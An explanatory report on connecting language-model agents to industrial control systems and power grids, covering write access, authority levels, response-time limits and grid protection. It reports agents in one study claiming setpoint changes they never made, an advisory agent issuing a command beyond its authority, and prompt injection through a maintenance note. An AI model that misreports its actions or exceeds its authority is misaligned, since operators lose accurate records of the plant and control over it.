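# Language-model agents acting on industrial control systems and critical infrastructure

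## Industrial control systems and the ways an agent can change them

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the controllers, operator screens and networks that run one plant or one network of equipment, such as a water works, a refinery, a pipeline or a section of the power grid. It is a type of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment, as opposed to the office IT that handles documents and payments. These systems have long run on fixed programs that engineers write and test in advance and operators supervise from a control room. Researchers and companies are now connecting them to software agents built on large language models, which read the state of a plant and choose actions that nobody specified beforehand. In May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) observed that such agents increasingly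 work in "mission-critical environments". The harm a wrong action can do depends first on what the agent can change.

### From a level sensor to an operator's screen

In an illustrative example, a pump fills a town's water tank, which is 5 metres deep, and the town's taps drain it. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a fixed program and sets outputs. The program keeps the level near a setpoint of 3 metres by starting the pump when the water falls half a metre below the setpoint and stopping it when the water rises half a metre above. While the pump runs, the level rises by about a metre an hour. At 4 metres, an alarm sounds in the control room. At 4.5 metres, a separate device with its own sensor cuts power to the pump, an automatic protective shutdown that engineers call a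 trip.

The sensor, controller and actuator (the part that moves something, here the pump) form a control loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the loop as the basic unit in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (September 2023), which NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened for revision. The tank's loop is closed because the pump changes the level, the sensor measures the new level, and the controller bases its next command on that measurement, without a person approving each start and stop.

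The PLC repeats a cycle for as long as it has power. As Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior explain in *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), the PLC first copies all its inputs into memory at one instant, so the values the program uses stay fixed while it runs. It then runs the program from beginning to end, stores the results and copies them to the outputs, which switch the pump on or off. Before starting again, it handles network traffic, updates its diagnostics and resets a watchdog, a timer that detects a stalled cycle. Each cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds.

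A command sent over the network normally changes a value in the PLC's memory, which affects the pump only if the program uses that value on a later pass through this cycle. The program also recalculates its outputs on every pass, so if somebody writes "pump on" directly to an output while the program's rules call for "pump off", the next pass can overwrite the command within a tenth of a second.

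Operators watch the level on a screen and can change the setpoint from there. If the tank stands on a hill some kilometres away, the screen belongs to a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which lets operators monitor and control distant equipment. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre collects readings from its field sites at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or every 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as needed. Operators may therefore see a level that is a minute old, while the PLC acts on one that is a fraction of a second old. Anything that works through SCADA, including a language model, gets the same delayed readings as the operators.

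Refineries, power stations and treatment works, which each occupy a single site, more often use a distributed control system (DCS). In a DCS, a supervisory controller sends setpoints to many local controllers, each of which controls one part of the process. Power grids combine both designs. A DCS runs each power station, and SCADA connects the control centre to substations and lines. An energy management system in the control centre uses the SCADA data to estimate the state of the whole network and calculate how much each generator should produce. Supervisory control is the level above the fast control loops that chooses their setpoints, and most proposals for language-model agents place the agent at this level.

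### The layers between the pump and the business network

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into levels using the Purdue model, which runs from the physical process up to the company's office network. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) used the model in guidance on AI in OT that they wrote with seven partner agencies. The right-hand column below gives their examples of how AI is or could be used at each level.

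| Level | Typical equipment | In the water example | AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Level sensor, pump | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | The PLC beside the tank | Small predictive models, for instance to spot anomalies |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | The control-room screen | Early warning of failing equipment |
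| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings) | Records of levels and pump hours | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Billing, planning, email | Language models and agents, for business processes and data analysis |

Language models thus usually sit at the top, possibly working on data that the plant has exported, while the equipment they might command sits at the bottom. Plant networks deliberately separate the two. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so a machine on level 4 cannot connect directly to anything on levels 2, 1 or 0. Some plants also install a unidirectional gateway, which physically allows data out but not in. Giving an agent write access, the ability to change something in the control system, therefore requires a change to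 the network as well as a user account. The owner must either move the agent down into the plant's own network or open a path that the network was designed to block.

The equipment also differs from office IT. NIST says OT components usually last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office IT, and that many older systems lack encryption, error logs or password protection. Operators often cannot restart a component to clear a fault because the process depends on it, and they may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. An agent connected to such a system may find no record of who changed what and no safe time to restart it.

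### A language model in a loop with tools

A language model takes in text and produces text, and an agent adds the means to act. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes agents as models that perceive their environment, make decisions and take actions. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on controllers, lists an agent's parts: a model, a prompt that sets out the task, a set of tools, a history of what has happened so far, and a runner, which is ordinary software around the model. On each turn the model selects one action. The runner validates the action, executes it and returns the result, which the model can use to choose its next action. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches the task's length limit.

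At the tank, an agent might call a tool to read the level in one turn, another to list recent alarms in the next, and a third to write a new setpoint in the turn after that. If the runner provides no tool for writing, the agent can only report what it finds. The tools therefore limit what the agent can do to the plant, and they are far easier for an engineer to inspect than the model is. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) connected agents to a working air-handling plant in South Korea through a single write path. Fixed software checked each command, wrote the value if the command passed, read the value back from the controller and recorded the outcome.

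A PLC program always produces the same outputs from the same inputs and stored values, but a language model often does not because, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, its engineers usually build some randomness into its answers. An agent that responded correctly to a low tank level on Monday may respond differently to identical readings on Tuesday. This makes the choice of what the agent can access more important.

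### Five kinds of write access

"Write access" covers five kinds of changes with very different consequences. They differ in how soon an error becomes noticeable and how much work it takes to correct.

The mildest change is usually to a setpoint. If the agent raises the tank's setpoint from 3 metres to 5, the program will stop the pump only at 5.5 metres, which is above the rim. From a starting level of 3.5 metres, the alarm sounds after half an hour and the trip stops the pump after an hour. Restoring the old setpoint before then undoes the error, and the town uses the extra water. There are fewer safeguards against a setpoint that is too low. At half a metre, the program does not start the pump until the tank is empty. The high-level trip does not help, and refilling takes hours. Plants commonly restrict setpoints to a permitted range, but *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), which tested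 agents on a simulated chemical plant, cautions that a setpoint within its range does not guarantee that the process stays within its safe limits.

Discrete commands such as "start", "stop", "open" and "close" act faster. If an agent switches the pump to manual and starts it, the program's stopping rule no longer applies, and the water rises until a person or the trip intervenes. If a valve downstream is shut, the pump can overheat long before the tank fills. Sending the opposite command will not repair a damaged pump or recover water lost through a drain valve. Discrete commands are also among the most useful an agent can give. In OperAItor, when a pump failed, the flow stopped until the standby pump was started, which the agents had permission to do.

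Changing an alarm or trip limit does not itself affect the water level. If the agent moves the high-level alarm from 4 metres to 6, the tank fills and empties as before, possibly for months. The error shows only when the level sensor sticks, the pump keeps running and no alarm sounds in the control room. If the agent has also raised the trip limit, the tank overflows. Either limit can be restored with a single write, so the only difficulty is knowing that it needs to be restored. Vyas and Mercangöz did not let their agents change trip thresholds.

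An agent with access to the control program can change the rule itself. If it reverses one comparison, then from the next pass of the cycle the pump starts when the tank is full and stops when it is empty. That fault is easy to notice, but a mistake in code that runs only after a power cut can stay hidden until one happens. To undo the change, engineers must load a trusted copy of the old program and check the values in the PLC's memory, since some survive a restart and may date from the faulty version. NIST advises that both vendor and user thoroughly test any change to OT software before it is made, and that the physical key found on many PLCs stay in the "Run" position except during active programming. Giving an agent permanent permission to reprogram the controller is hard to reconcile with that advice.

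Firmware is the vendor's software that runs the device underneath the control program. Network configuration determines which devices can reach one another. A failed firmware update can leave the tank's PLC unable to start, and the pump then stays in whatever state its wiring determines. If a network address is wrong, the pump may still work correctly under local control while the control-room screen goes blank. In both cases the agent has probably cut the connection it would need to correct the mistake. A technician then has to drive to the tank, perhaps with a replacement device. NIST notes that OT owners sometimes depend on a single vendor for support.

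This order is only a guide. Changing a setpoint in a chemical reactor can be more dangerous than changing the firmware of a car-park barrier. The kind of access indicates how an error will behave, but estimating the harm requires knowledge of the process.

### Three levels of authority

Permission to use a tool still leaves open whether a person must agree each time. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, a framework for judging the actions that language models propose in industry, distinguish three levels of authority:

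- Advisory: the agent explains, recommends checks and suggests calling for help, and cannot issue an executable command to the plant.
- Supervised: the agent proposes limited corrective actions, and a person approves each one before it takes effect.
- Constrained autonomous: the agent acts alone, within a fixed list of actions and fixed operating limits.

An agent's authority in this scheme can shrink during an event, for example when a sensor becomes unreliable, but the agent cannot expand it by claiming to need more. An advisory agent that issues the command to start the standby pump has failed, even if it reasoned correctly that the pump should start. One of the framework's test cases covers this situation, and the only acceptable response is to pass the problem to someone with the authority to act.

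An owner has good reason to set the level separately for each kind of write access. The same agent might adjust the tank's setpoint alone between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, ask before starting a pump, and only comment on alarm limits. The agents in OperAItor and in Joo and Kim's plant acted alone, but only on listed setpoints and, in OperAItor, on equipment such as pumps. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend more caution than was applied in either experiment. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

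### Why a command to equipment differs from an edit to a file

Much of what agents do outside industrial systems is office work. In its summary of the joint guidance on agents that CISA announced in May 2026, the law firm Reed Smith lists editing files and filling in forms as typical actions. An agent can see the result of a file edit at once and undo it by restoring a saved copy. Habits that work well for these tasks can fail when an agent controls industrial equipment such as a tank.

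The effect of a physical action takes time to appear. A minute after the agent starts the pump, the level has risen by less than two centimetres, which the sensor's noise may hide. If the agent concludes that nothing has happened and acts again, the effects of both actions will arrive together later. Real processes can be slower still. The control loops in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant took 8 to 33 minutes to settle after a setpoint change. In Joo and Kim's plant, the humidity measure that the agents were controlling reached its target band 15 to 21 minutes after their first accepted command. The room temperature took about an hour in the runs that succeeded.

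Some effects of a command, such as spilled water, remain after the command is withdrawn. Protective equipment can also have lasting effects. The trips in OperAItor latch, meaning that they hold the plant in its protected state until someone resets them, even after the temperature or pressure has returned to normal. Restoring the old setpoint therefore does not restart the plant. In four of the twenty scenarios, all involving lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found that none of the individual commands they evaluated would have resolved the fault.

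A controller can accept a command without the process responding. The value may have no role in the control loop, the program may overwrite it on the next pass, a trip may take priority, or the valve may be stuck. Zhou and colleagues ran 240 trials on real PLCs connected to simulated processes. In 62 of them, the agent changed a value that the control loop used but failed to keep the process in the state it was aiming for. Reading the value back shows only that the controller stored it, so confirming that the water moved requires a later reading from the level sensor.

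An agent's own account of what it changed is weaker evidence than the write path's log or the sensors. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 live runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. In one run, an agent reported five such changes in a little over three hours without issuing a single command. Operators therefore have to check both the log and the sensors to find out what happened.

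### Safety and security

Engineers distinguish safety from security. Safety, as CISA and ASD's ACSC define it, concerns physical harm to people and property from the equipment that OT controls. Security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and the systems that hold it, usually against an attacker. A tank overflowing because a sensor stuck is a safety failure, while a stranger copying the pump schedule is a security breach even if it causes no physical harm. NIST ranks safety first in OT and considers a security measure unacceptable if it impairs safety. For example, a login screen could impair safety by delaying an operator during an emergency.

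The two need different checks, as an experiment in *MARS* (2026) demonstrates. A controller in a small manufacturing line ran several applications at once, and only one was allowed to record whether a workpiece was good or should go to the discard station. The researchers had a different application write "discard" before it did. The value was legitimate and the control program behaved as designed, but the workpiece went to the wrong place. A check on the value alone could not have caught this, because the proper and improper entries were identical. The difference was which application wrote the value, and the physical result depended on when it was written.

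Errors and attacks can be hard to tell apart when a language-model agent controls equipment. The agent may raise the tank's setpoint because it misread a trend, or because an attacker planted instructions in a maintenance note it was reading, a technique known as prompt injection. The PLC receives the same number from the same authorised source in both cases. An upper limit on the setpoint and the separate trip each protect the tank either way, but operators cannot tell from these safeguards whether they need to correct the agent's knowledge of the plant or shut out an intruder. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise owners to log the AI's inputs as well as its outputs, and to record its actions under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines.

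## Deciding whether a language model is fast and predictable enough

A correct command can still do harm if it arrives late, so an owner has to know an agent's timing before judging its decisions. Engineers call a controller deterministic, in the real-time sense, when it answers within a known worst-case time on every cycle. An average response time can hide a long delay. A controller that answers in 1 millisecond on 999 cycles and in 5 seconds on the thousandth averages about 6 milliseconds, but the equipment runs on an old command for those 5 seconds. Jitter is the variation in response time, and *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) measures it as the longest response time minus the shortest.

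Slow processes also need determinism, meaning predictable timing. ETSI's *TS 122 104* (2024), a specification for industrial uses of 5G networks, lists determinism as a requirement of both factory automation and process automation, the control of continuous processes. It lists low latency (typically below 10 milliseconds) as a requirement only of factory automation.

An experiment at the DIII-D fusion facility in the United States shows that a fast neural network can still lack predictable timing. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026) ran a small network 1,000 times a second on one processor core. On an idle core it produced an output in about a third of a millisecond, well within its deadline. When four other programs competed for the core, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Without changing the network or the processor, the researchers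 then gave the network real-time priority, so that the operating system always ran it ahead of the other programs, and it missed none.

### How often controllers must act

The table gives typical intervals for four kinds of control and the number of cycles that pass during a 5-second wait. The first two rows come from traffic definitions drafted for an IEEE group on industrial networks, and the last two from *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023).

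| Task | Typical interval | Cycles in 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Motion control, such as synchronised motors | 0.1 to 2 milliseconds | 2,500 to 50,000 |
| PLC exchanging data with sensors and actuators | 2 to 20 milliseconds | 250 to 2,500 |
| Process loops for flow, level or temperature | Seconds | A few at most |
| Choosing the most economical setpoints | Hours to a few days | None |

In the IEEE definitions, a motion-control message that misses its deadline is useless for that cycle, and the application tolerates no losses. Applications in the PLC row can usually tolerate one to four consecutive missing messages. A language model that takes seconds to answer is too slow for both. Process loops are borderline, depending on the process, and setpoint optimisation leaves ample time.

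### Measured response times

In July 2025, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, sent the same question to several cloud models every hour for five days. Llama 3.1 405B took between 6.5 and 450 seconds to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro was far steadier, and the standard deviation of its response times was under 4% of their mean. The table compares the Llama result with results from three other papers that report a spread. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, timed a cloud model that controlled two small laboratory heaters and revised its answers when a check rejected them. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *ARID*, ran a small model on an industrial computer to extract data from maintenance records. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) measured models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements.

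| Model and task | Where it ran | Typical response | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, fixed question (Bian and colleagues) | Cloud | Not given | 6.5 to 450 s |
| OpenAI model with checks, heaters (Vyas and Mercangöz) | Cloud | Mean 34 s | 11 to 73 s |
| Qwen2.5 3B, maintenance records (Chen and Kuo) | On site | Median 5.3 s | 99% within 5.7 s, slowest 11.9 s |
| X-VLA, robot movements (*VLA-HWBench*) | On site | Median 0.077 s | Middle 90% from 0.076 to 0.079 s |

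Language models can respond faster when the task is short. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), median response times ranged from 0.26 seconds for a small model on a local graphics processor (GPU) to 1.74 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the cloud. The most capable models of late 2026 are often slower because they reason before answering. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, the highest-scoring model took 200 seconds to begin its answer, while a model with just over half its score took 5 seconds.

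An owner cannot learn the worst-case response time from such rankings. According to Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, each figure averages the medians of repeated runs over five days, and timeouts count towards a separate error rate. Even the 99th percentile can understate the worst case. Chen and Kuo's slowest response took twice as long as their 99th percentile, and they caution that their measurements are "not a hard real-time worst-case guarantee".

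A useful test has to resemble the real job, including the amount of text the agent reads. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, takes 1.3 seconds to begin answering a prompt of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) and 17.4 seconds for one of 850,000. An agent with weeks of alarms and readings in its prompt will therefore be slower than it was on its first day. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) also recorded faster responses from GPT-4.1 at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, so a trial run on a Sunday may underestimate weekday delays.

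### What a delay does to a control loop

How much delay a loop can tolerate depends on how strongly the controller reacts. The tank is an integrating process: the flow into it determines how fast the level changes, and the level adds up those changes over time. Suppose a variable-speed pump replaces the on-off pump, and the controller corrects the level at a rate proportional to the error *x*, the difference between the level and its setpoint. The constant of proportionality is the gain *K*. If a dead time *T* passes between measuring the level and acting on it, then

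d*x*/d*t* = −*K* · *x*(*t* − *T*)

With no delay, any positive gain brings the error smoothly to zero. A delay makes the controller respond to an old error, so it keeps pushing the level in the same direction for a while after the level has reached the setpoint. If the gain is too high, each overshoot is larger than the last.

At the border between shrinking and growing swings, the error oscillates steadily, as *x* = sin(*ωt*). Putting this into the equation gives

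*ω* · cos(*ωt*) = −*K* · sin(*ωt* − *ωT*)

The two sides first match when *ωT* = π/2, a quarter of a cycle, because the right-hand side then becomes *K* · cos(*ωt*). This gives *ω* = *K*, so the loop is stable only when the gain *K* is below π/(2*T*).

A delay of 0.1 seconds therefore allows a gain of up to 15.7 per second, and a delay of 5 seconds only 0.31. Since a loop takes roughly 1/*K* to correct an error, the loop with the 5-second delay must be 50 times slower. Good settings are lower than these limits. For the loop to return to its setpoint without overshoot, the gain must stay below about 0.37/*T*, or 0.07 per second for a 5-second delay.

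An owner can also use the formula in reverse to find the longest delay a given loop tolerates. If the tank's controller responds to a half-metre error by moving the level at one metre an hour, its gain is 2 per hour. The loop is stable with delays of up to 47 minutes and doesn't overshoot with delays of up to 11 minutes. A motor-speed loop with a gain of 100 per second becomes unstable when the delay reaches 16 milliseconds. The same language model could be fast enough for the tank but hundreds of times too slow for the motor.

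### Irregular delays and missing answers

The derivation assumed a constant delay. When the delay varies in an unknown pattern up to some maximum, stability is guaranteed only if the gain is below 1.5 divided by that maximum, so the slowest response sets the limit even if most are quick. For the Llama model that Bian and colleagues timed, the limit is 0.003 per second based on the slowest response, compared with 0.24 per second based on the fastest.

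The relevant delay is longer than the response time, because a command stays in force until the next one replaces it, and the measurement it was based on keeps getting older. If an agent makes back-to-back calls that each take 10 seconds, that measurement is 20 seconds old by the time a new command arrives, or 30 seconds old if one call fails.

A single late answer can reverse the corrections made by many good ones. Suppose a model sets the rate of correction directly, with a gain of 0.1 per second, and each command holds until the next. If the next command comes after 5 seconds, the error has halved. If it comes after 30 seconds, the process has passed the setpoint and the error is twice its original size in the other direction. If the command due at 30 seconds also fails and the old one holds for 60 seconds, the error is five times its original size. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) describes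 a milder form of this problem in robots, which repeat stale actions when the model takes longer than the 33-millisecond control period.

Delay can cause more delay. Vyas and Mercangöz's agent averaged 34 seconds per decision on the real heaters but 12 seconds on a simulation that paused while the model worked. The real heaters kept running, so new readings conflicted with the model's predictions, and the model needed more attempts to produce an acceptable answer. Tests on a simulator that pauses for the model will not show this effect.

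### Which remedies help

Slow answers, inconsistent answers and the lack of a guaranteed maximum response time are separate problems, but buyers tend to hear about remedies for slowness. The table shows how much three common remedies help.

| Remedy | Slow answers | Different answers to the same input | No worst-case time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | Shortens them | No effect | Does not supply one |
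| Small local model | Often shortens them | Removes unannounced changes by a vendor | Removes internet and vendor queues, but supplies no bound by itself |
| Fixed decoding | Can lengthen them | Can remove the variation | Does not supply one |

Faster hardware helps little when the model shares it with other work. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) simulated a chip that ran both a language model and periodic motor control. The motor control missed 74% of its deadlines. With faster memory it still missed 72%, because it could not interrupt the model's long computations.

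A small local model lets the owner control the machine it runs on, the software version and the other programs running beside it, but it may be less accurate. In telecommunications, some network control loops run every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) concludes that smaller models still have difficulty meeting strict time limits once the time to build the prompt, call tools and send data over the network is included.

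Fixed decoding makes the model choose its most probable next token every time instead of drawing one at random. A shared server may still give different answers to the same input, because rounding in its arithmetic can depend on which other requests it is processing. Full repeatability can slow responses considerably. In a heavily loaded test in *LLM-42* (2026), one serving system's repeatable mode raised the median response time from 2.8 to 10.6 seconds and the 99th percentile from 17 to 71 seconds. The paper's own method adds much less delay when only a few requests need repeatable answers.

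A repeatable model gives the same answer to the same input, but readings from a real plant are almost never identical. The model may still answer very differently when the level changes from 3.00 to 3.01 metres, whereas a proportional controller's output changes only by the gain times that centimetre. A repeatable model can also be wrong in the same way every time, although engineers can at least reproduce the error.

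To get a worst-case response time, an engineer has to design the whole system for it, with a reserved processor, real-time priority and caps on prompt and answer length. Even then, testing can't rule out a slower response later. A simpler measure is a timer in ordinary software that stops waiting for the model at a deadline and applies a fallback that engineers chose in advance. The plant's response to a missing answer then has a worst-case time, even though the model still doesn't.

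### Putting the model above a conventional controller

Most designs avoid the problem by keeping the model out of the fast loop. *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey by Du and Chan (2026), describes an arrangement in which a conventional controller runs the process, typically on a scale of milliseconds. The model may change the controller's setpoints, limits or other parameters every few seconds or minutes, and software checks each change before it takes effect. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the previous values. At the tank, the PLC would keep the level near 3 metres even if the model did not respond all day, and the town would lose only the benefit of a better setpoint.

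In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) use the same layers to help plants recover from faults. They consider cloud models suitable for batch processes and slow supervisory tasks that allow tens of seconds per decision. They advise against using their approach where the process needs a reaction within milliseconds, or where existing rules already cover the likely faults.

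Some timing limits remain even with the layers. A model that moves the setpoint in response to the level closes an outer loop around the inner one, and the dead-time limit applies to the outer loop too. The outer loop's delay includes the time the inner loop takes to settle, which can be many minutes.

In an emergency, the model's answer must also arrive while there is still time to act safely. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) points out that, in systems that must react to obstacles, computing and network delays can push a decision past that point. An owner can add up the worst-case times for detecting a fault, getting an answer, checking it, getting any approval and waiting for the equipment to respond, then compare the total with the time before the process reaches its limit. The tank's level takes half an hour to rise from its alarm to its trip, so even a 450-second answer leaves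 about 22 minutes for the other steps. Some power-grid faults leave less than a second for the whole sequence.

A language model acting as a slow supervisor can also meet its deadline but choose a bad setpoint, which a conventional controller will then steadily hold. Du and Chan treat a model's false output as a disturbance and reason that a bounded error in the controller's parameters causes a bounded error in its commands, provided that the controller responds smoothly to those parameters. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and they identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The argument also requires a bound on the model's error. For the tank, a permitted range of 2.5 to 3.5 metres provides one, because any setpoint the model picks is then within a metre of the best one in that range.

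Checking that a setpoint falls within an allowed range is less helpful when several variables affect one another. Vyas, Gill and colleagues give the example of a valid temperature setpoint that the plant cannot reach because its cooling is already at full capacity. Reducing throughput may be the better decision. A simulation of the plant can expose the mistake before the command is sent, but even a short simulation takes up most of the time available for each attempt. The researchers therefore allow the model only a few attempts before control passes to a fallback that engineers designed in advance.

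## The automatic controls that already run power grids

Power grids have relied on automatic control for decades. When a generator fails or lightning strikes a line, devices respond before anyone in the control room has read the alarm. These devices act in a closed loop on equipment that serves millions of people, so they are the obvious standard for judging a language-model agent with similar access.

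A grid has to produce almost exactly as much power as its customers use at every moment, and the frequency of its alternating current shows whether the two match. All the large generators on a connected network turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 60 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. If customers draw more power than the generators produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent's bulk power system, the high-voltage generation and transmission network. Its *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) divides the correction of such imbalances into stages that take from seconds to hours.

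The table covers the stages that matter most here, together with the controls that disconnect equipment in an emergency.

| Control | Speed | What it measures | What it may do | How engineers test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Often under a tenth of a second | Current and voltage at one place | Open particular circuit breakers | Simulated faults, reviews of real operations |
| Governor | Milliseconds to seconds | Speed of its own generator | Raise or lower that generator's output | Comparison of output with frequency after real disturbances |
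| Underfrequency load shedding | Fractions of a second to seconds | Local frequency | Disconnect preselected customers | Simulation at least every five years, reviews after events |
| Remedial action scheme | Fractions of a second to minutes, depending on the problem | Listed outages or grid conditions | Take listed actions, such as disconnecting a generator | Approval before use, then a test every 6 or 12 years |
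| Automatic generation control | A command every 2 to 6 seconds | Frequency and power flows to neighbouring areas | Raise or lower participating generators | A performance score over 12 months |
| Economic dispatch | Commonly every 5 minutes | Expected demand, generators' prices, line limits | Set new output targets | Runs on saved grid data, limit checks on each solution |

### The first minutes after a power station fails

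The generators' spinning parts store energy, and this energy covers a shortfall for the first moments. Engineers express it as an inertia constant *H*, the stored energy divided by the generators' rated power. A system with an *H* of 4 seconds stores as much energy as its generators produce in 4 seconds at full output. If the system loses a fraction Δ*P* of its generation, the spinning parts supply the missing power and slow down. Their energy depends on the square of their speed, which puts a 2 into the formula for how quickly the frequency *f* first changes from its normal value *f*₀:

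d*f*/d*t* = −Δ*P* · *f*₀ / (2*H*)

If a 60 Hz system with an *H* of 4 seconds loses 3% of its generation, its frequency initially falls at 0.03 × 60 / (2 × 4) = 0.225 Hz per second. If nothing responded, the frequency would reach 59.5 Hz in about 2.2 seconds. In much of North America, automatic devices start disconnecting customers at about that level. A language model that took 5 seconds to answer would deliver its first command when the frequency was near 58.9 Hz.

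Governors respond first. A governor measures its own generator's speed and, when the speed drops, admits more steam, water or fuel in an amount determined by its droop setting. With 5% droop, a 5% fall in frequency (3 Hz) calls for a change equal to the generator's full capacity. Smaller falls call for proportionally less, so a fall of 0.1 Hz calls for 0.1 / 3, or about 3.3% of capacity. If every generator had this setting and room to increase its output, the 3% loss would be covered at 59.91 Hz. The generators would not need to communicate, because the frequency is practically the same everywhere and each one contributes in proportion to its size.

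Governors on real grids supply less power than this. They don't respond to small deviations, and NERC's *Primary Frequency Control* (2023) recommends that this deadband be no wider than 0.036 Hz in the eastern and western networks. A deadband of that width cuts the response to a 0.1 Hz deviation to just over 2% of capacity. Turbines also need several seconds to change their output, so the frequency dips below its settling point first. Many generators are already near full output and can add little. In one Texas event that NERC analyses, the grid lost 759 MW, about 1.2% of its generation, and the frequency fell by 0.118 Hz. Governors supplied 581 MW, and demand fell by the other 178 MW, mainly because motors slow down and use less power at a lower frequency. The governors supplied under 1% of total generation, while the ideal 5% droop would have supplied nearly 4%.

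Governors stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 60 Hz. Automatic generation control (AGC) does that from the control centre. Each control area calculates its area control error, which in simplified form is

ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10*B* · (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

*B* is a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, that represents the area's duty to support the frequency. In NERC's example, an area with a *B* of −50 has arranged to import 300 MW but is importing 310, while the frequency is 60.01 Hz. The first part of the formula gives −10 MW. The second adds 5 MW, because an area should produce slightly less when the frequency is high. The result is −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more. AGC software recalculates the error at least every six seconds and signals generators to raise or lower their output. Restoring the frequency after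 a large loss can take 5 to 15 minutes, or sometimes longer.

Economic dispatch then calculates the cheapest way to meet the expected demand without overloading a line, and gives each generator a new target. It is the slowest control in the table and the only one that accounts for the whole network's costs and limits together.

### Controls that disconnect equipment

A short circuit can destroy equipment before a governor has moved a valve, so grids also use protective relays. Each relay measures current and voltage at one point and opens a circuit breaker when they match the pattern of a fault. Engineers set neighbouring relays so that the one closest to the fault acts first, with the next as a backup. NERC describes the aim as protection that operates "in the intended sequence". The relays' owners must also investigate suspicious operations. Under the version of the rule summarised by Texas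 RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, they have 120 days to establish whether the protection acted wrongly and 60 more to plan a correction.

If a shortfall is too large for the governors, underfrequency load shedding disconnects customers in blocks. The Australian Energy Market Operator's *Under Frequency Load Shedding Requirements* (2023) specifies five stages for a 50 Hz network in Western Australia. The first stage disconnects 15% of the load at 48.75 Hz, and each later stage disconnects another 15% after a further drop of 0.25 Hz. In North America, NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires a programme that can handle, in simulations, a shortfall of up to 25% of the load.

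A remedial action scheme deals with a specific weakness in a network. For example, if two particular lines fail while a power station is exporting heavily, the scheme might disconnect one of the station's generators before the remaining line overloads. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) requires the owner to submit the triggering conditions, the actions and a summary of any technical studies before the scheme enters service. A reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide area of the grid, must approve it. Unless the scheme cannot cause widespread trouble, planners must also check that the grid stays stable if one faulty component triggers it at the wrong time.

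### What the trust rests on

Each of these controls except economic dispatch has a narrow job, and engineers specified its response in advance. A governor's response to frequency is nearly linear outside the deadband, so engineers can measure it at a few points and predict the response in between. A load-shedding relay is even simpler to test, because engineers only have to check a threshold, a delay and a breaker.

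The controls also depend on one another's settings. NERC's *Primary Frequency Control* describes a common failure in which a governor raises a generator's output after a disturbance, and the plant's own controller then lowers the output back to the plant's target. Both controllers work as set, but the grid loses the extra power while it still needs it. Engineers prevent this by making the plant's target depend on frequency too. An agent that held a power station at a fixed output could cause the same failure, even though each command would look like a routine setpoint change.

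Testing continues after installation. Texas RE's *BAL-001-TRE-3* requires monthly scores for each generating unit's frequency response, averaged over the preceding 12 months. Initial and sustained responses have separate scores, and a unit that does well on the first but badly on the second may have the output-controller problem. After a remedial action scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should have, its owner normally has 120 days to help analyse whether the conditions should have triggered it, whether it responded as designed and whether its action helped.

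### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with an estimated 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

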